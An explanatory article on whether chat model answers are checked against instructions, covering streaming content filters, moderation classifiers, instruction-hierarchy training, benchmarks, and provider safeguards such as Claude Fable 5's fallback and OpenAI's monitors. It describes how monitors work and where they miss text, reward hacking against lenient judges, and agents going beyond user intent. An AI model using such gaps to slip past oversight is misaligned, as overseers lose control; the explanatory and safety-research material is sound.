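# Is a chat model's answer checked against its instructions after it is written?

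## What would count as a separate check that enforces instructions?

A separate check that enforces instructions would be a second program that compares the finished answer from a chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with the user's instructions and lets it through only if the two agree. The instructions might be to answer in French, keep to one paragraph, or leave out jargon. Large providers do run programs that examine answers, but mostly for dangerous or abusive content, and those programs might not catch an answer that is merely too long.

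Here, an instruction is any direction the model should follow, whoever gave it. A separate check is a program or second model that examines the answer but takes no part in writing it. A model that counts its own words as it writes is not running a separate check.

### How an answer reaches the screen

A chat model writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model processes all the text so far, including the part of the answer already written, and computes a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, until the model produces a token that marks the end of the answer. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a documentation page for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts, gives an example in which the answer to "What is color?" goes out as "Color", then "is", then "a", each in its own message.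 Some models first write private working notes, which may include a sketch of the answer, but they still write the answer itself token by token, so it isn't complete until the last one.

The software around the model can wait for that last token and then show everything, or it can stream, showing each piece as it arrives. OpenAI's developer guide, *Streaming API responses*, says that its servers generate the whole output before sending any of it by default, and that a developer has to switch streaming on. Chat products usually stream. *Real‑Time AI Streaming with Azure OpenAI and SignalR* (pranav_pratik, 2025), on Microsoft's community site, explains that waiting for a full answer feels slow and loses people's attention.

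Checking the finished answer is hard to combine with streaming, which lets the user start reading almost at once. Suppose a model writes 25 words a second. If a check needs the complete text first, the user waits about five seconds to see a 130-word answer and a full minute to see a 1,500-word one. If the answer fails and the model has to write it again, the wait roughly doubles. The software could instead show the text as it is written and remove it after a failed check, but by then the user has probably read it.

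*From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a paper on stopping harmful answers early, calls a check on the complete text "full detection" and gives delay as its drawback. "Partial detection" can interrupt the answer midway, but the checking program has to process the growing text repeatedly. It also tends to stop bad answers late, because it judges complete texts better than fragments.

Cloud companies that rent out models let customers choose between delaying an answer and risking that users see unfiltered text. *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes two modes. In synchronous mode, the filter scans each chunk of the answer before releasing it. In asynchronous mode, chunks go straight to the user while the scan runs, so when the filter finds something, it blocks only the chunks still to come.

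Microsoft offers much the same pair of modes, and its documentation gives an example of the asynchronous one. A user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", the model starts to supply them, and the service passes the tokens on immediately. The filter later reports protected material in roughly a thousand characters that the service has already sent, and ends the stream. Microsoft therefore advises developers who choose this mode to write their own code for removing text from the screen. Microsoft (2023) at first limited the mode to approved customers because harmful passages might reach users before the filter flagged them, but Microsoft now lists it as open to all.

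### Whose instructions?

Three parties can give a chat model instructions. The provider is the company that trained the model, the operator is a business or public body that builds a chat service on someone else's model, and the user is the person typing. *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave, distinguishes the same three. Operators mostly give their instructions in the system prompt, a text placed before the conversation that sets the model's task and limits. The user may never see it. In one of Anthropic's examples, an airline uses the system prompt to tell the model not to discuss the weather, presumably so that customers don't mistake a comment about the weather for official information about delays.

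These instructions can conflict, and providers rank them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's public rulebook for its models gives every instruction an authority level. No user or operator can override the rule against helping with a bomb. The rule against abuse is only a default, so the model should generally comply when a user asks it to insult him for fun.

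A checker would need the operator's instructions as well as the user's message. Suppose an operator's system prompt requires bullet points in every answer and does not allow users to change that, a restriction Anthropic permits. If a user asks for no bullet points, the right answer still uses them, but a checker with only the user's message would reject it. A checker would also need to avoid reading requests too literally. Anthropic notes that a user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so a program that accepted only one word would reject a good answer.

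The provider's safety rules are easier to check in one practical respect, because they apply in every conversation. A provider can train one program to recognise weapons advice and run it on all traffic. A 100-word limit applies in one conversation, often to a single reply, so a general checker would first have to work out from the conversation what to test.

### Where compliance can come from

When an answer does follow the instructions, any of several things may be responsible. In rough order of time they are:

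1. Training, which changes the model itself, before any conversation starts, so that it tends to do what people ask.
2. The system prompt. Lawfare quotes a line from the one for Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model to leave out bullet points, headers and the like whenever a person asks for minimal formatting. That line is one more instruction to the model. It does not test whether the model obeyed.
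3. An input filter, which examines the user's message. It usually relies on a classifier, a model that scores text for belonging to a category such as weapons advice.
4. Constrained decoding, which restricts the tokens the model may produce next, so that the output has to fit a given format.
5. A streaming check, which runs while the model is writing and can stop the answer partway.
6. A check on the finished answer.
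7. Offline review, which takes place after the user has the answer. GovAI's *Preventing AI Misuse* describes its use against misuse: the provider detects a first offence, or an attempt at one, and limits what that user can do afterwards.

Only the streaming check and the check on the finished answer are separate checks that could stop a bad answer on its way to the user. Offline review is also separate, but it happens after the user has received the answer. An input filter doesn't examine the answer, and constrained decoding is part of how the software produces it.

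Real systems don't always keep these mechanisms separate. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that detect likely attempts to produce spam or malware. The system then adds instructions to the system prompt, so the filter works by changing what the model reads. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic stops Claude from responding. Microsoft runs both the user's message and the model's answer through a group of classifiers for harmful content, so one product can contain an input filter and an answer check that detect the same things.

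BlueDot Impact, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, describes such filters as an extra layer for harmful content that training failed to prevent. OpenAI makes a similar distinction when it says that its Model Spec covers the model's behaviour, while monitoring and policy enforcement belong to the product around it. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully match the Spec, so there are failures a check could catch. That doesn't mean a check exists for every part of the Spec, which covers tone and format as well as dangerous topics such as bombs.

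### Enforcement and monitoring

When a check detects a problem, its configuration determines what happens next. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three options. The filter can block the content and show a standard message instead, mask personal details by replacing a name with a tag, for example, or only record what it found without acting on it. In AWS's example of the last option, the record shows that the filter found violence and that the action was "NONE".

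A check enforces a rule only if the system blocks, replaces or rewrites an answer that fails. If the system only flags the answer and the user still receives it unchanged, the check is monitoring, even if someone later reads the record and suspends the account.

OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that scores a generated answer, and in its guide it tells them to treat the scores as signals, not as an automatic decision to block. The scores don't change how the main model writes its answer, so anything is enforced only if the developer's own code acts on them. When an answer is streamed, the scores still arrive only once the full output is available, so a developer who wants to act on them before the user reads anything has to hold the answer back.

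A check can produce a false positive, by flagging an acceptable answer, or a miss, by letting a bad one through. Stricter settings reduce misses but increase false positives. AWS's filter at high strength, for instance, blocks content even when it detects a problem with only low confidence. OpenAI warns that a refusal can be flagged just because it discusses the harmful thing the user wanted.

Judging unfinished text probably makes both errors more common. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba and Wataoka, 2026) reports F1 scores for an existing streaming classifier. F1 has a maximum of 100 and falls with either kind of error. The classifier scored 86.7 on requests, which it could read whole, and 80.4 on answers as they streamed. The two scores come from different test material, so the gap is only suggestive. The paper's own classifier estimates how harmful the rest of the answer is likely to be,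 instead of waiting for the text to turn harmful. It scored 1.5 points higher on both requests and answers.

For any chat service and any instruction, the question is whether a separate check on the answer exists, what it tests, and whether a failed test changes what the user receives.

### A 100-word answer that runs to 130

A user asks for an explanation of the water cycle in "exactly 100 words, no bullet points". The model writes 130 words of decent prose, with no bullet points. Does anything detect the 30 extra words?

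Training has given the model a tendency to aim for about 100 words, but it ended before this conversation began, so it cannot compare this answer with this request. The system prompt may be one reason the answer has no bullet points, but it is only text and cannot count words. An input filter checks the request, finds nothing harmful in a question about rain, and lets it pass.

Constrained decoding could enforce some instructions, at least in principle. A developer could forbid any token that opens a bullet point at the start of a line, or write a rule that counts words and ends the answer after the hundredth, though this might well cut it off mid-sentence. But somebody has to write such a rule in advance, and a user who types "exactly 100 words" into a chat window does not create one. Services commonly cap the length of answers, but Microsoft's sample request sets a maximum of 800 tokens,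 which is far too high to stop an English answer at 130 words.

A streaming check could catch the error at the 101st word, and the program needed is trivial. Yet the streaming checks that providers describe look for harmful content or protected material and do not count words. Even a word counter would have to either cut the answer off, leaving it incomplete, or replace it, removing text the user has already read. An 80-word answer would be harder to handle, because the check could not detect that it was too short until it had ended.

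An operator whose service always needs 100 words could easily add a counter that checks the finished answer. The ready-made tools check for other things. OpenAI's moderation model has 13 categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm, violence and illicit advice, but none concerns length or format, so it would not be expected to flag 130 harmless words about evaporation. Offline review comes too late for this user, and at Anthropic it looks for abuse by summarizing conversations and searching the summaries for patterns across an account. One overlong answer would be unlikely to stand out. Unless the operator has built a length check, the user gets 130 words and the system doesn't record the error.

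Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests such as how to make a chemical weapon, but people still find ways around that training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the separate classifiers Anthropic developed in response. The classifier that checks answers scores the text at every token and can stop an answer partway. The updated version in that paper increased refusals by 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a successor that needs far less computing power.

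OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may delay the stream for a user who seems to be breaking its policies while it runs additional checks, and if those fail, no tokens appear. This counts as enforcement, and it shows that a provider will accept the delay when the risk is high enough. OpenAI can also block the user, or cut off an operator whose traffic keeps crossing the risk threshold, usually after seven days.

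All of these systems test for danger. If the same user had asked for a reply of no more than 50 words and the model had refused in 90, a check for dangerous chemistry would not block the refusal for being too long.

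## How does training make a chat model follow instructions, and how reliably?

If no program counts the words of an answer, a model that keeps to a 100-word limit does so mainly because of its training. Training sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how probable each next token is. The weights normally stay fixed while people use the model, so what the model learned in training has to work in conversations the developers never saw.

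### From predicting text to answering requests

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a large collection of text. A model with only this training continues a text plausibly but doesn't necessarily do what the text asks. Given the request "Explain the water cycle", it might produce a second exam question, about rivers, because exam papers list questions one after another. *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023) describes instruction-following as something developers have "grafted onto" such a model with highly imperfect tools.

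One way to train a model to follow instructions is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect requests paired with good answers and adjust the weights so that the model gives each token of those answers a higher probability. The model learns the general pattern of answering requests, but the training data for this step contains only good answers, with no examples of what to avoid.

Preference training adds comparisons between answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) did much to make it standard. Its developers asked people to rank several of the model's answers to the same request, then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The main model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and the training software changed the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many developers now use direct preference optimization (DPO), which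 skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives IFEval scores for successive versions of Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). IFEval covers 25 kinds of instruction that a short program can verify, such as a length limit or a required keyword. The model scored 72.8 after imitation and 81.1 after DPO.

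Training a model on people's preferences is an imprecise way to teach it to keep to a word limit. Someone comparing two explanations of the water cycle may well choose the clearer one, even if it is 130 words long and over the limit.

### Putting the system prompt first

A model also has to learn whose instruction to follow when two conflict. In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an explicit ranking called the instruction hierarchy. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which the system prompt forbids revealing a PIN, the user asks for it, and the model should refuse. OpenAI now splits the system prompt into a system message from the provider and, one rank lower, a developer message from the operator. The user's message ranks next, and results from tools such as web search rank last.

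The exact rule first eliminates every answer that breaks the highest-ranking instructions. It then eliminates answers that break instructions at each lower rank, skipping any instruction that would leave no answer. If an operator requires French, a user's request for English would leave no answer, so the model should ignore it. The model should still follow a request for fewer than 100 words, which is compatible with French.

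To train this, Guo and colleagues chose rules that are easy to follow on their own, such as including the word "kiwi" or writing valid JSON, a common data format. A failure therefore probably means the model followed the wrong instruction, not that the task was too hard. A second model, with no safety guardrails, writes a message designed to make the first one break the rule. It tests the message on the first model and revises it based on the result, up to a fixed number of attempts. A short program then checks whether the first model's answers follow the rule, and training rewards those that do.

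Some of the tasks are harmless requests that look forbidden. One system prompt, for example, includes a password and a note that it isn't confidential. Refusing counts as a failure there, because otherwise the model could get the reward by refusing whenever a password came up.

With this training, the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini on 16 tests of the hierarchy rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Its score against people actively trying to break the rules rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model on ordinary chat requests fell slightly, from 71% to 66%. Its score on conflicts between the provider's message and the operator's stayed at 86%.

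*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) reports that providers typically rely on dedicated training to make models put higher-ranking instructions first. It also cites several evaluations in which commercial models followed the lower-ranking instruction instead.

### One training step, from prompt to update

For instructions that a program can test, developers can replace the reward model with that program. They call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

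Take the request "Explain the water cycle in no more than 100 words." The developer pairs it with a tiny program that splits an answer at the spaces, counts the pieces, and returns 1 if there are 100 or fewer and 0 if there are more. The model writes several answers to the same request. Because the software picks tokens partly at random, the answers differ. In this invented example there are four:

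| Answer | Words | Reward | Score relative to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 1 | +1.73 |
| B | 112 | 0 | −0.58 |
| C | 130 | 0 | −0.58 |
| D | 141 | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column shows each reward minus the group's average of 0.25, divided by the standard deviation of about 0.433. For answer A, that is 0.75 / 0.433, or 1.73. The training software then changes the weights so that the tokens of answer A become slightly more probable after this request and the tokens of the other three answers become slightly less probable.

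This is the usual form of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Pyatkin and colleagues used it with 16 answers per request. Each step barely changes the model, but they ran about 2,000 steps in a day on eight graphics processors.

If all four answers had been too long, each would have scored the group's average and the model would have learned nothing from the request. The method therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time. *VerIF* (2025), which studies this kind of training, found that two models trained by imitation had room to improve. Their success rate on IFEval was more than 20% higher when any success in 64 attempts counted than when they had only one attempt.

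The provider can release the model without the word counter used in training, and the model will still tend to stay under 100 words because that tendency is now in its weights. So the finished service may have no checker even if the model was trained with a strict one.

Starting from the DPO version of Tülu 3, Pyatkin and colleagues raised the model's score on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark, from 81.1 to 92.2. Its score on length instructions rose from 68.6 to 89.3, so it still failed roughly one in ten of them.

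The model also learned something narrower than "obey the number in the request". In one experiment, models trained with limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested with limits of 1 to 20 consistently did worse than models trained on the same range as the test. Models trained on a wider range that included the test's numbers did as well as those trained on the test's range, or better.

A program rewards only what it tests, so one that checks only whether an answer is under 100 words would reward "Rain falls, then evaporates" despite how little it explains. Pyatkin and colleagues found that their trained models tended to put the rule ahead of the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, many ordinary models write a decent recipe but break the rule, while the trained models tend to follow the rule but write a worse recipe. The score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general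 chat quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. The researchers suggest adding a reward based on preferences, so that the quality of the answer also counts.

### Instructions that no program can test

A short program can't decide whether an answer suits a ten-year-old or sounds like a tour guide. For requirements like these, developers can write a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about the answer, and prompt a language model, called an LLM judge, to decide whether the answer meets each requirement. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier project, AdvancedIF, in which people wrote the questions and the judge's verdicts served as rewards in training. Developers can release the model without the judge, just as they can release it without the word counter.

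Models acting as judges are often too lenient. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) compared a program with GPT-4o as checkers of answers to requests with five instructions each. The program found that 57.4% of the answers met all five, while GPT-4o passed 81.5%. Training with a judge that lenient would reinforce many bad answers and encourage reward hacking, where a model learns to satisfy the judge without doing the task. For this reason, Guo and colleagues left out every task that a program could not grade.

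### Scores in 2026

IFEval no longer separates good models from mediocre ones. Pyatkin and colleagues note that even some very small models score above 80% on it, and they suspect that developers have trained models too closely on its 25 kinds of instruction. Their replacement, IFBench, adds 58 new kinds of instruction to requests from real users. One requires the answer to contain two statements for every question it asks. Ai2 published a comparison of leading models on IFBench in May 2026, and Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, keeps a running table of results on its *IFBench Benchmark* page.

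Other tests cover whole conversations. Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* tests four skills: keeping to an instruction from the first message, using details the user mentioned earlier, revising a text over several rounds, and staying consistent with earlier replies. For each conversation, a person wrote a yes-or-no question about the final reply, and an LLM judge answers it. ComplexIF spreads its instructions over several messages, and the final answer passes only if it satisfies all of them. One part of the test uses format rules that programs check, and the other uses rubrics about things like tone and audience. *Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* (2026) measures how well models that handle both images and text follow the system prompt.

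| Test | Best score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| IFBench (Artificial Analysis; comparison from Ai2) | Grok 4.3: 83.3% | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5: 54.3–58.6% |
| MultiChallenge (Scale Labs) | Muse Spark: 75.5% | gpt-oss-120b: 45.3% |
| ComplexIF, format rules (Xu and colleagues) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 48.4% | Average of 14 models: 25.1% |
| ComplexIF, rubrics (Xu and colleagues) | Claude Opus 4.6: 76.5% | Lowest of 14 models: 53.0% |
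| System-prompt adherence (*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict*) | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7: 36.2% | – |

These percentages don't measure the failure rate in everyday use, because the test makers looked for hard cases. Scale Labs kept a conversation only if at least three of six leading models from 2024 failed it. ComplexIF's format rules include placing a keyword at an exact position in the text, which few users ask for. Across all models, answers met 37.5% of the individual format rules but 90.6% of the individual rubric items, which are closer to what people normally request. Models newer than those in the table may also do better.

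IFBench scores have risen quickly. In July 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues reported scores below 50% for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has since scored 77.1%. Progress has been uneven, and general ability doesn't explain the differences. Claude Opus 4.7 tied with Gemini 3.1 Pro on Artificial Analysis's overall index, yet none of the three Claude models tested reached 59% on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that laboratories concentrate their later training on coding and tool use, and that precise instruction-following rarely improves as a by-product. If he is right, models learn to follow instructions precisely largely through training aimed at that skill.

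Revising a text over several rounds is models' weakest of the four skills tested in MultiChallenge. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reported an average score of about 38.5% on this skill, and 57.5% for the best model. Remembering an instruction seems to cause less trouble, at least in short conversations. Xu and colleagues found that models obeyed a rule from the first message as often as one from the last in conversations with four to ten user messages. This may not hold in much longer conversations. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests conversations of 50 turns and counts a reply as correct only if it meets every rule in force at that point. According to Xu and colleagues, accuracy on this test falls as the conversation grows, most of all when the user keeps adding rules.

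*Compliance, Capability, and Conflict* reports that adding a system message also made all 16 models worse at the underlying task. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped from 83.1 to 52.4. In the Qwen3-VL family, larger models were worse at following the system message when it conflicted with the user's instructions, apparently because they were better at following the user. In contrast to the low scores above, Guo and colleagues report 96% on System IFEval, which tests simple format rules in the system prompt. How well a model follows its system prompt evidently depends heavily on what the prompt asks for.

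Letting a model reason before it answers usually helps it follow instructions. Reasoning raised Qwen3.5 27B's score on ComplexIF's format rules from 22.3% to 37.6%, perhaps because the model can plan its answer around them. Claude Opus 4.6 is an odd exception in Scale Labs' table, scoring 56.0% without reasoning and 37.2% at the maximum setting.

### Ten instructions at 95% each

Suppose a model follows any single instruction 95% of the time, and a system prompt contains ten of them. If the failures are independent, the chance that one answer satisfies all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. An operator who tests each instruction separately may therefore see few failures, even though about four in ten answers break at least one instruction. With twenty instructions, the chance of satisfying all of them falls to about 36%. To satisfy all ten in 95% of answers, the model would have to follow each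 one about 99.5% of the time.

Harada and colleagues attached between one and ten compatible instructions to each of 216 writing tasks, changing only the number of instructions. For all ten models they tested, the share of answers that followed every instruction fell as the number rose. A simple statistical model, fitted to results for up to nine instructions, predicted the success rate for ten with an average error of three percentage points. Most of the models tested date from 2024, but newer ones show the same pattern. In ComplexIF, the average pass rate was 33.4% with one format rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three.

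However, failures on separate rules are not quite independent. If they were, a model with a 33.4% chance of following each rule would pass only 11.2% of tasks with two rules and 3.7% with three, well below the rates Xu and colleagues found. Part of the gap comes from averaging over strong and weak models, since the strong ones account for most of the passes on harder tasks. The researchers also discarded any task that a strong model could not solve in eight attempts, which probably removed the worst combinations of rules.

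Results on the rubric half of ComplexIF are closer to the simple calculation. Its tasks have 6.8 items on average, and 0.906 to the power of 6.8 is about 51%. The 14 models scored between 53.0% and 76.5%. Assuming that the items are independent gives a somewhat low estimate, but a far better one than the 90.6% for single items.

Rules can also interfere with each other, which would make the results worse than the calculation suggests. Harada and colleagues found that the success rate for individual instructions fell as more were added. But Xu and colleagues found that it stayed roughly flat, between 33.4% and 40.1%, for one to three format rules.

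### Evidence that the ability is in the weights

A high score alone doesn't show that the model itself followed the instructions, since a commercial service might correct answers before the tester sees them. This is less of a concern with open-weight models, because their developers publish the weights and researchers can run the model on their own machines with little more than the software that picks tokens.

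Pyatkin and colleagues trained and tested their own versions of Tülu 3. In the tests, a program scored the answers but did not repair them, so the gain on IFEval must have come from the change in the weights. On ComplexIF's format rules, the open-weight Qwen3.6 27B matched two commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, a commercial model, broke at least one rule in more than half of ComplexIF's format tasks. Short programs can detect every one of those failures, so the model's score should have been much higher if the service had run such programs and made the model rewrite bad answers. This applies to the version the researchers tested, and a consumer app built on the same model could in principle run these checks.

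Researchers can also study instruction-following through a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. They train a linear probe, a very small classifier, to read these numbers. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024) asked if a probe could use activations to predict whether a model would follow an instruction.

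The researchers combined each of 100 writing tasks with five kinds of instruction, such as including a keyword or ending with a set phrase. Four small open models answered, and a program recorded which answers complied. The researchers trained the probe on 70 of the tasks and tested it on the other 30. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen success a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect prediction.

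The probe scored between 0.74 and 0.88, depending on the model, when it used activations from after the request but before the first word of the answer. It did about as well at the end of the answer, but little better than chance in the middle. So some of what determines whether these models comply is already present before a separate check would have any answer to examine.

Heo and colleagues then pushed the activations, as each model wrote, in the direction that the probe associated with success. Compliance rose in all four models, for example from 58% to 64% in Mistral 7B and from 57% to 59% in the smallest Llama. Pushing in a random direction lowered it. The gains are small, but they suggest that the signal helps produce compliance.

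But the signal does not generalize to kinds of instruction the probe wasn't trained on. When the researchers left one kind out of the training and tested the probe only on that kind, the average score fell to between 0.50 and 0.56. Training on 25 kinds instead of five didn't help. The signal is also more closely related to how a request is worded than to how hard it is, which may be why rephrasing a request sometimes gets a model to comply. Another paper led by Heo, *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025), found that internal signals improve predictions of failure somewhat but remain inadequate in more complex cases.

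*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies conflicts between instructions of different rank. The best probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone reached about 0.80, without access to the activations. The paper also cautions against reading too much into the higher score, because a model that sometimes follows one instruction and sometimes the other must represent the difference somewhere, so a probe ought to be able to find it.

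## What do the large chat products check in their answers, and can a user tell?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all document separate checks on answers, nearly all of them for dangerous, abusive or legally risky content. Their main public descriptions don't mention checking whether an ordinary chat answer has the length, format or tone the user asked for. The closest is an OpenAI monitor that checks for actions the user didn't ask for. It covers AI agents, which are models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks.

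A company could check the length of its chat model's answers without disclosing it, since companies keep some details of their safeguards private so that attackers can't study them. But they would have little reason to hide a word counter, and a provider that could guarantee exact lengths would presumably advertise this to the developers who pay for its models.

### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's classifiers are themselves Claude models. As Anthropic explained in 2025, it prompts or fine-tunes each one to detect a specific kind of policy violation, and several can watch the same conversation at once. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, lists five categories that a classifier can report when it declines a request:

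- "cyber", such as help with malware
- "bio", such as dangerous laboratory methods
- "frontier_llm", help with developing competing AI models
- "reasoning_extraction", attempts to make the model write out its internal reasoning
- "general_harms", anything else that Anthropic's usage policy covers

Some refusals fit none of these and have no category at all.

The list includes a rule that has little to do with weapons or abuse. Anthropic's commercial terms restrict the use of Claude to build competing models, and a classifier now enforces that restriction. But none of the five categories covers an answer that is too long or in the wrong language.

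No classifier on the list makes the model follow a format instruction, and one can stop it from doing so. A developer who asks for a "reasoning" field in JSON output, or for a scratchpad section before the answer, can trigger the reasoning category, even if the request is in a system prompt or tool description. Anthropic advises asking for a short explanation instead.

A refusal is a form of enforcement, and it can arrive before the model has written anything or partway through the answer. If it arrives partway through, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. By default the request stays refused, but a developer can arrange for another Claude model to answer it.

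Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence of how often these classifiers are wrong. When a refusal arrives before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in categories where it measures few false positives. As of September 2026, those were biology, competing models and reasoning extraction. Cybersecurity and general harms were not included, which suggests that Anthropic was less confident about refusals in those areas. The guide gives no error rates for any category.

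### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

The clearest public example of an answer check in a large chat product came in June 2026, when Anthropic released one new model in two versions. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners, and Claude Fable 5 went to everyone else. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report published with them, both have the same weights, but Fable 5 has additional safeguards.

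Those safeguards are classifiers that look for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (training another model on Claude's output), and work on building frontier AI. When a classifier fires in Anthropic's own apps, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8 at the time of release, answers instead, and the app shows the user which model it used. The API, which developers use to connect their software to the model, returns a block with a structured reason by default, but developers can choose automatic fallback instead.

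On cybersecurity tasks, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8, because Opus 4.8 answered once Fable 5's classifiers had fired. Where they didn't fire, Fable 5's scores were broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so these results are unusually direct evidence of what a separate check does.

According to the launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, more than 95% of sessions in early data had no fallback. The remaining sessions, under 5%, include both correct detections and false positives, and Anthropic gave no breakdown. The figure is a share of sessions, not messages. If each affected session had ten messages and a classifier flagged only one of them, the flag rate per message would be below 0.5%.

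Some of the flags were mistaken. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" caused a switch to the weaker model the day after launch, but got a normal answer a day later. Anthropic had expected such errors. It acknowledged in the system card that it had prioritized broad coverage to launch sooner, and Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) quotes a company representative as saying that the safeguards might initially block some benign requests.

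Later versions still use fallback. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, a product page from November 2026, says that most Claude apps send flagged cybersecurity questions to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology questions to the newer Opus 5. Anthropic also reports that an update to Fable 5's biology safeguards substantially reduced false positives.

With fallback, two models can each write part of the same answer. Suppose a developer has turned on fallback on Anthropic's servers, and a classifier fires after Fable 5 has streamed two paragraphs about computer viruses. A second model continues from those paragraphs in the same stream, and the API marks where the models switched. Without streaming, the API drops what Fable 5 wrote and the second model starts afresh. If the user had asked for 100 words, the two parts of the streamed answer would together need to fit that limit, but the documented process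 includes no step that counts the total.

After a message is flagged, later messages in the same conversation may also go straight to the fallback model for about an hour if server-side fallback is on, because Anthropic expects the first model to decline again. These later responses carry no handoff marker, since no model declined that time, but the developer can still check a separate field to see which model answered.

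### The safeguard users were not supposed to notice

Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the first version of Fable 5's system card, which described an earlier form of the safeguard against frontier AI development. Anthropic would make Claude less effective at tasks such as designing AI chips or building systems to train large models. There would be no fallback, and the measures would "not be visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

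The system card listed three possible methods. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. Steering vectors change its activations as it writes, and Heo and colleagues used a similar method to push small models towards compliance. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of weights, which can be added to the original model. All three alter how the model writes the answer, so the user would have received a worse answer and seen no block, replacement or error message.

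Anthropic wrote that it had already "implemented" the measures when it launched the model on Tuesday, 9 June. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model to help with their work or measure its abilities properly. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, asked why Anthropic didn't simply use a classifier and a visible fallback, as it did for biology.

Anthropic agreed to do so late on Wednesday, according to Understanding AI. By 11 June, it had rewritten the system card to describe a safeguard that sends these requests to an Opus model. The silent version was public for about two days.

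Users learned about it from a paragraph on page 13 of a document of more than 300 pages, not from the product. A researcher who got a disappointing answer could not have told deliberate weakening from an ordinary mistake. Comparing many answers from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 might have revealed a pattern, but few people had access to both.

Anthropic's products may still steer some answers in less visible ways. Its spam and malware classifiers can add instructions to the system prompt, and Anthropic doesn't mention telling the user when this happens. It intends these instructions to prevent harmful output rather than to hold back competitors, but the two could look much the same to a user.

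### OpenAI's monitors

OpenAI often checks content in two stages, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*. Small, fast classifiers first pick out material on subjects such as biology and self-harm. They miss little, but they also flag much that is harmless. A slower model called Safety Reasoner then reviews the flagged material and sorts the main model's output into detailed categories to determine how the system should respond.

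This takes a lot of computing. In some launches, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total computing. That may help explain why providers don't have a reasoning model read every answer for tone or scope, but not why they don't check length, since a length check needs almost no computing.

Safety Reasoner is internal, but OpenAI has released a similar model, gpt-oss-safeguard, that developers can run themselves. It decides whether a piece of content breaks a written policy. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* compares the two on tests of harmful content. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation test, the internal model had an F1 score of 82.8% and the larger public model 82.9%. On ToxicChat, a test of toxic conversations, the internal model scored 81.3% and the larger public model 79.3%. The public model is therefore a reasonable stand-in on these tests, but they don't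 cover instructions about word limits or bullet points. OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still do better than a model reasoning from a written policy.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further checks on the model, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A misuse monitor for biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks examines relevant requests and answers, sends riskier cybersecurity content for closer review, and blocks responses that go beyond OpenAI's policy. Another set of classifiers reads the model's activations. If the activations suggest that harmful content may be coming, the system pauses the stream for a separate, closer check.

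Astra's misalignment monitor comes closest to checking whether an agent follows the user's instructions. It reads the agent's private reasoning, actions and conversation, and looks for signs that the agent is going beyond what the user intended. OpenAI's examples are moving sensitive data without permission and making destructive changes the user never requested.

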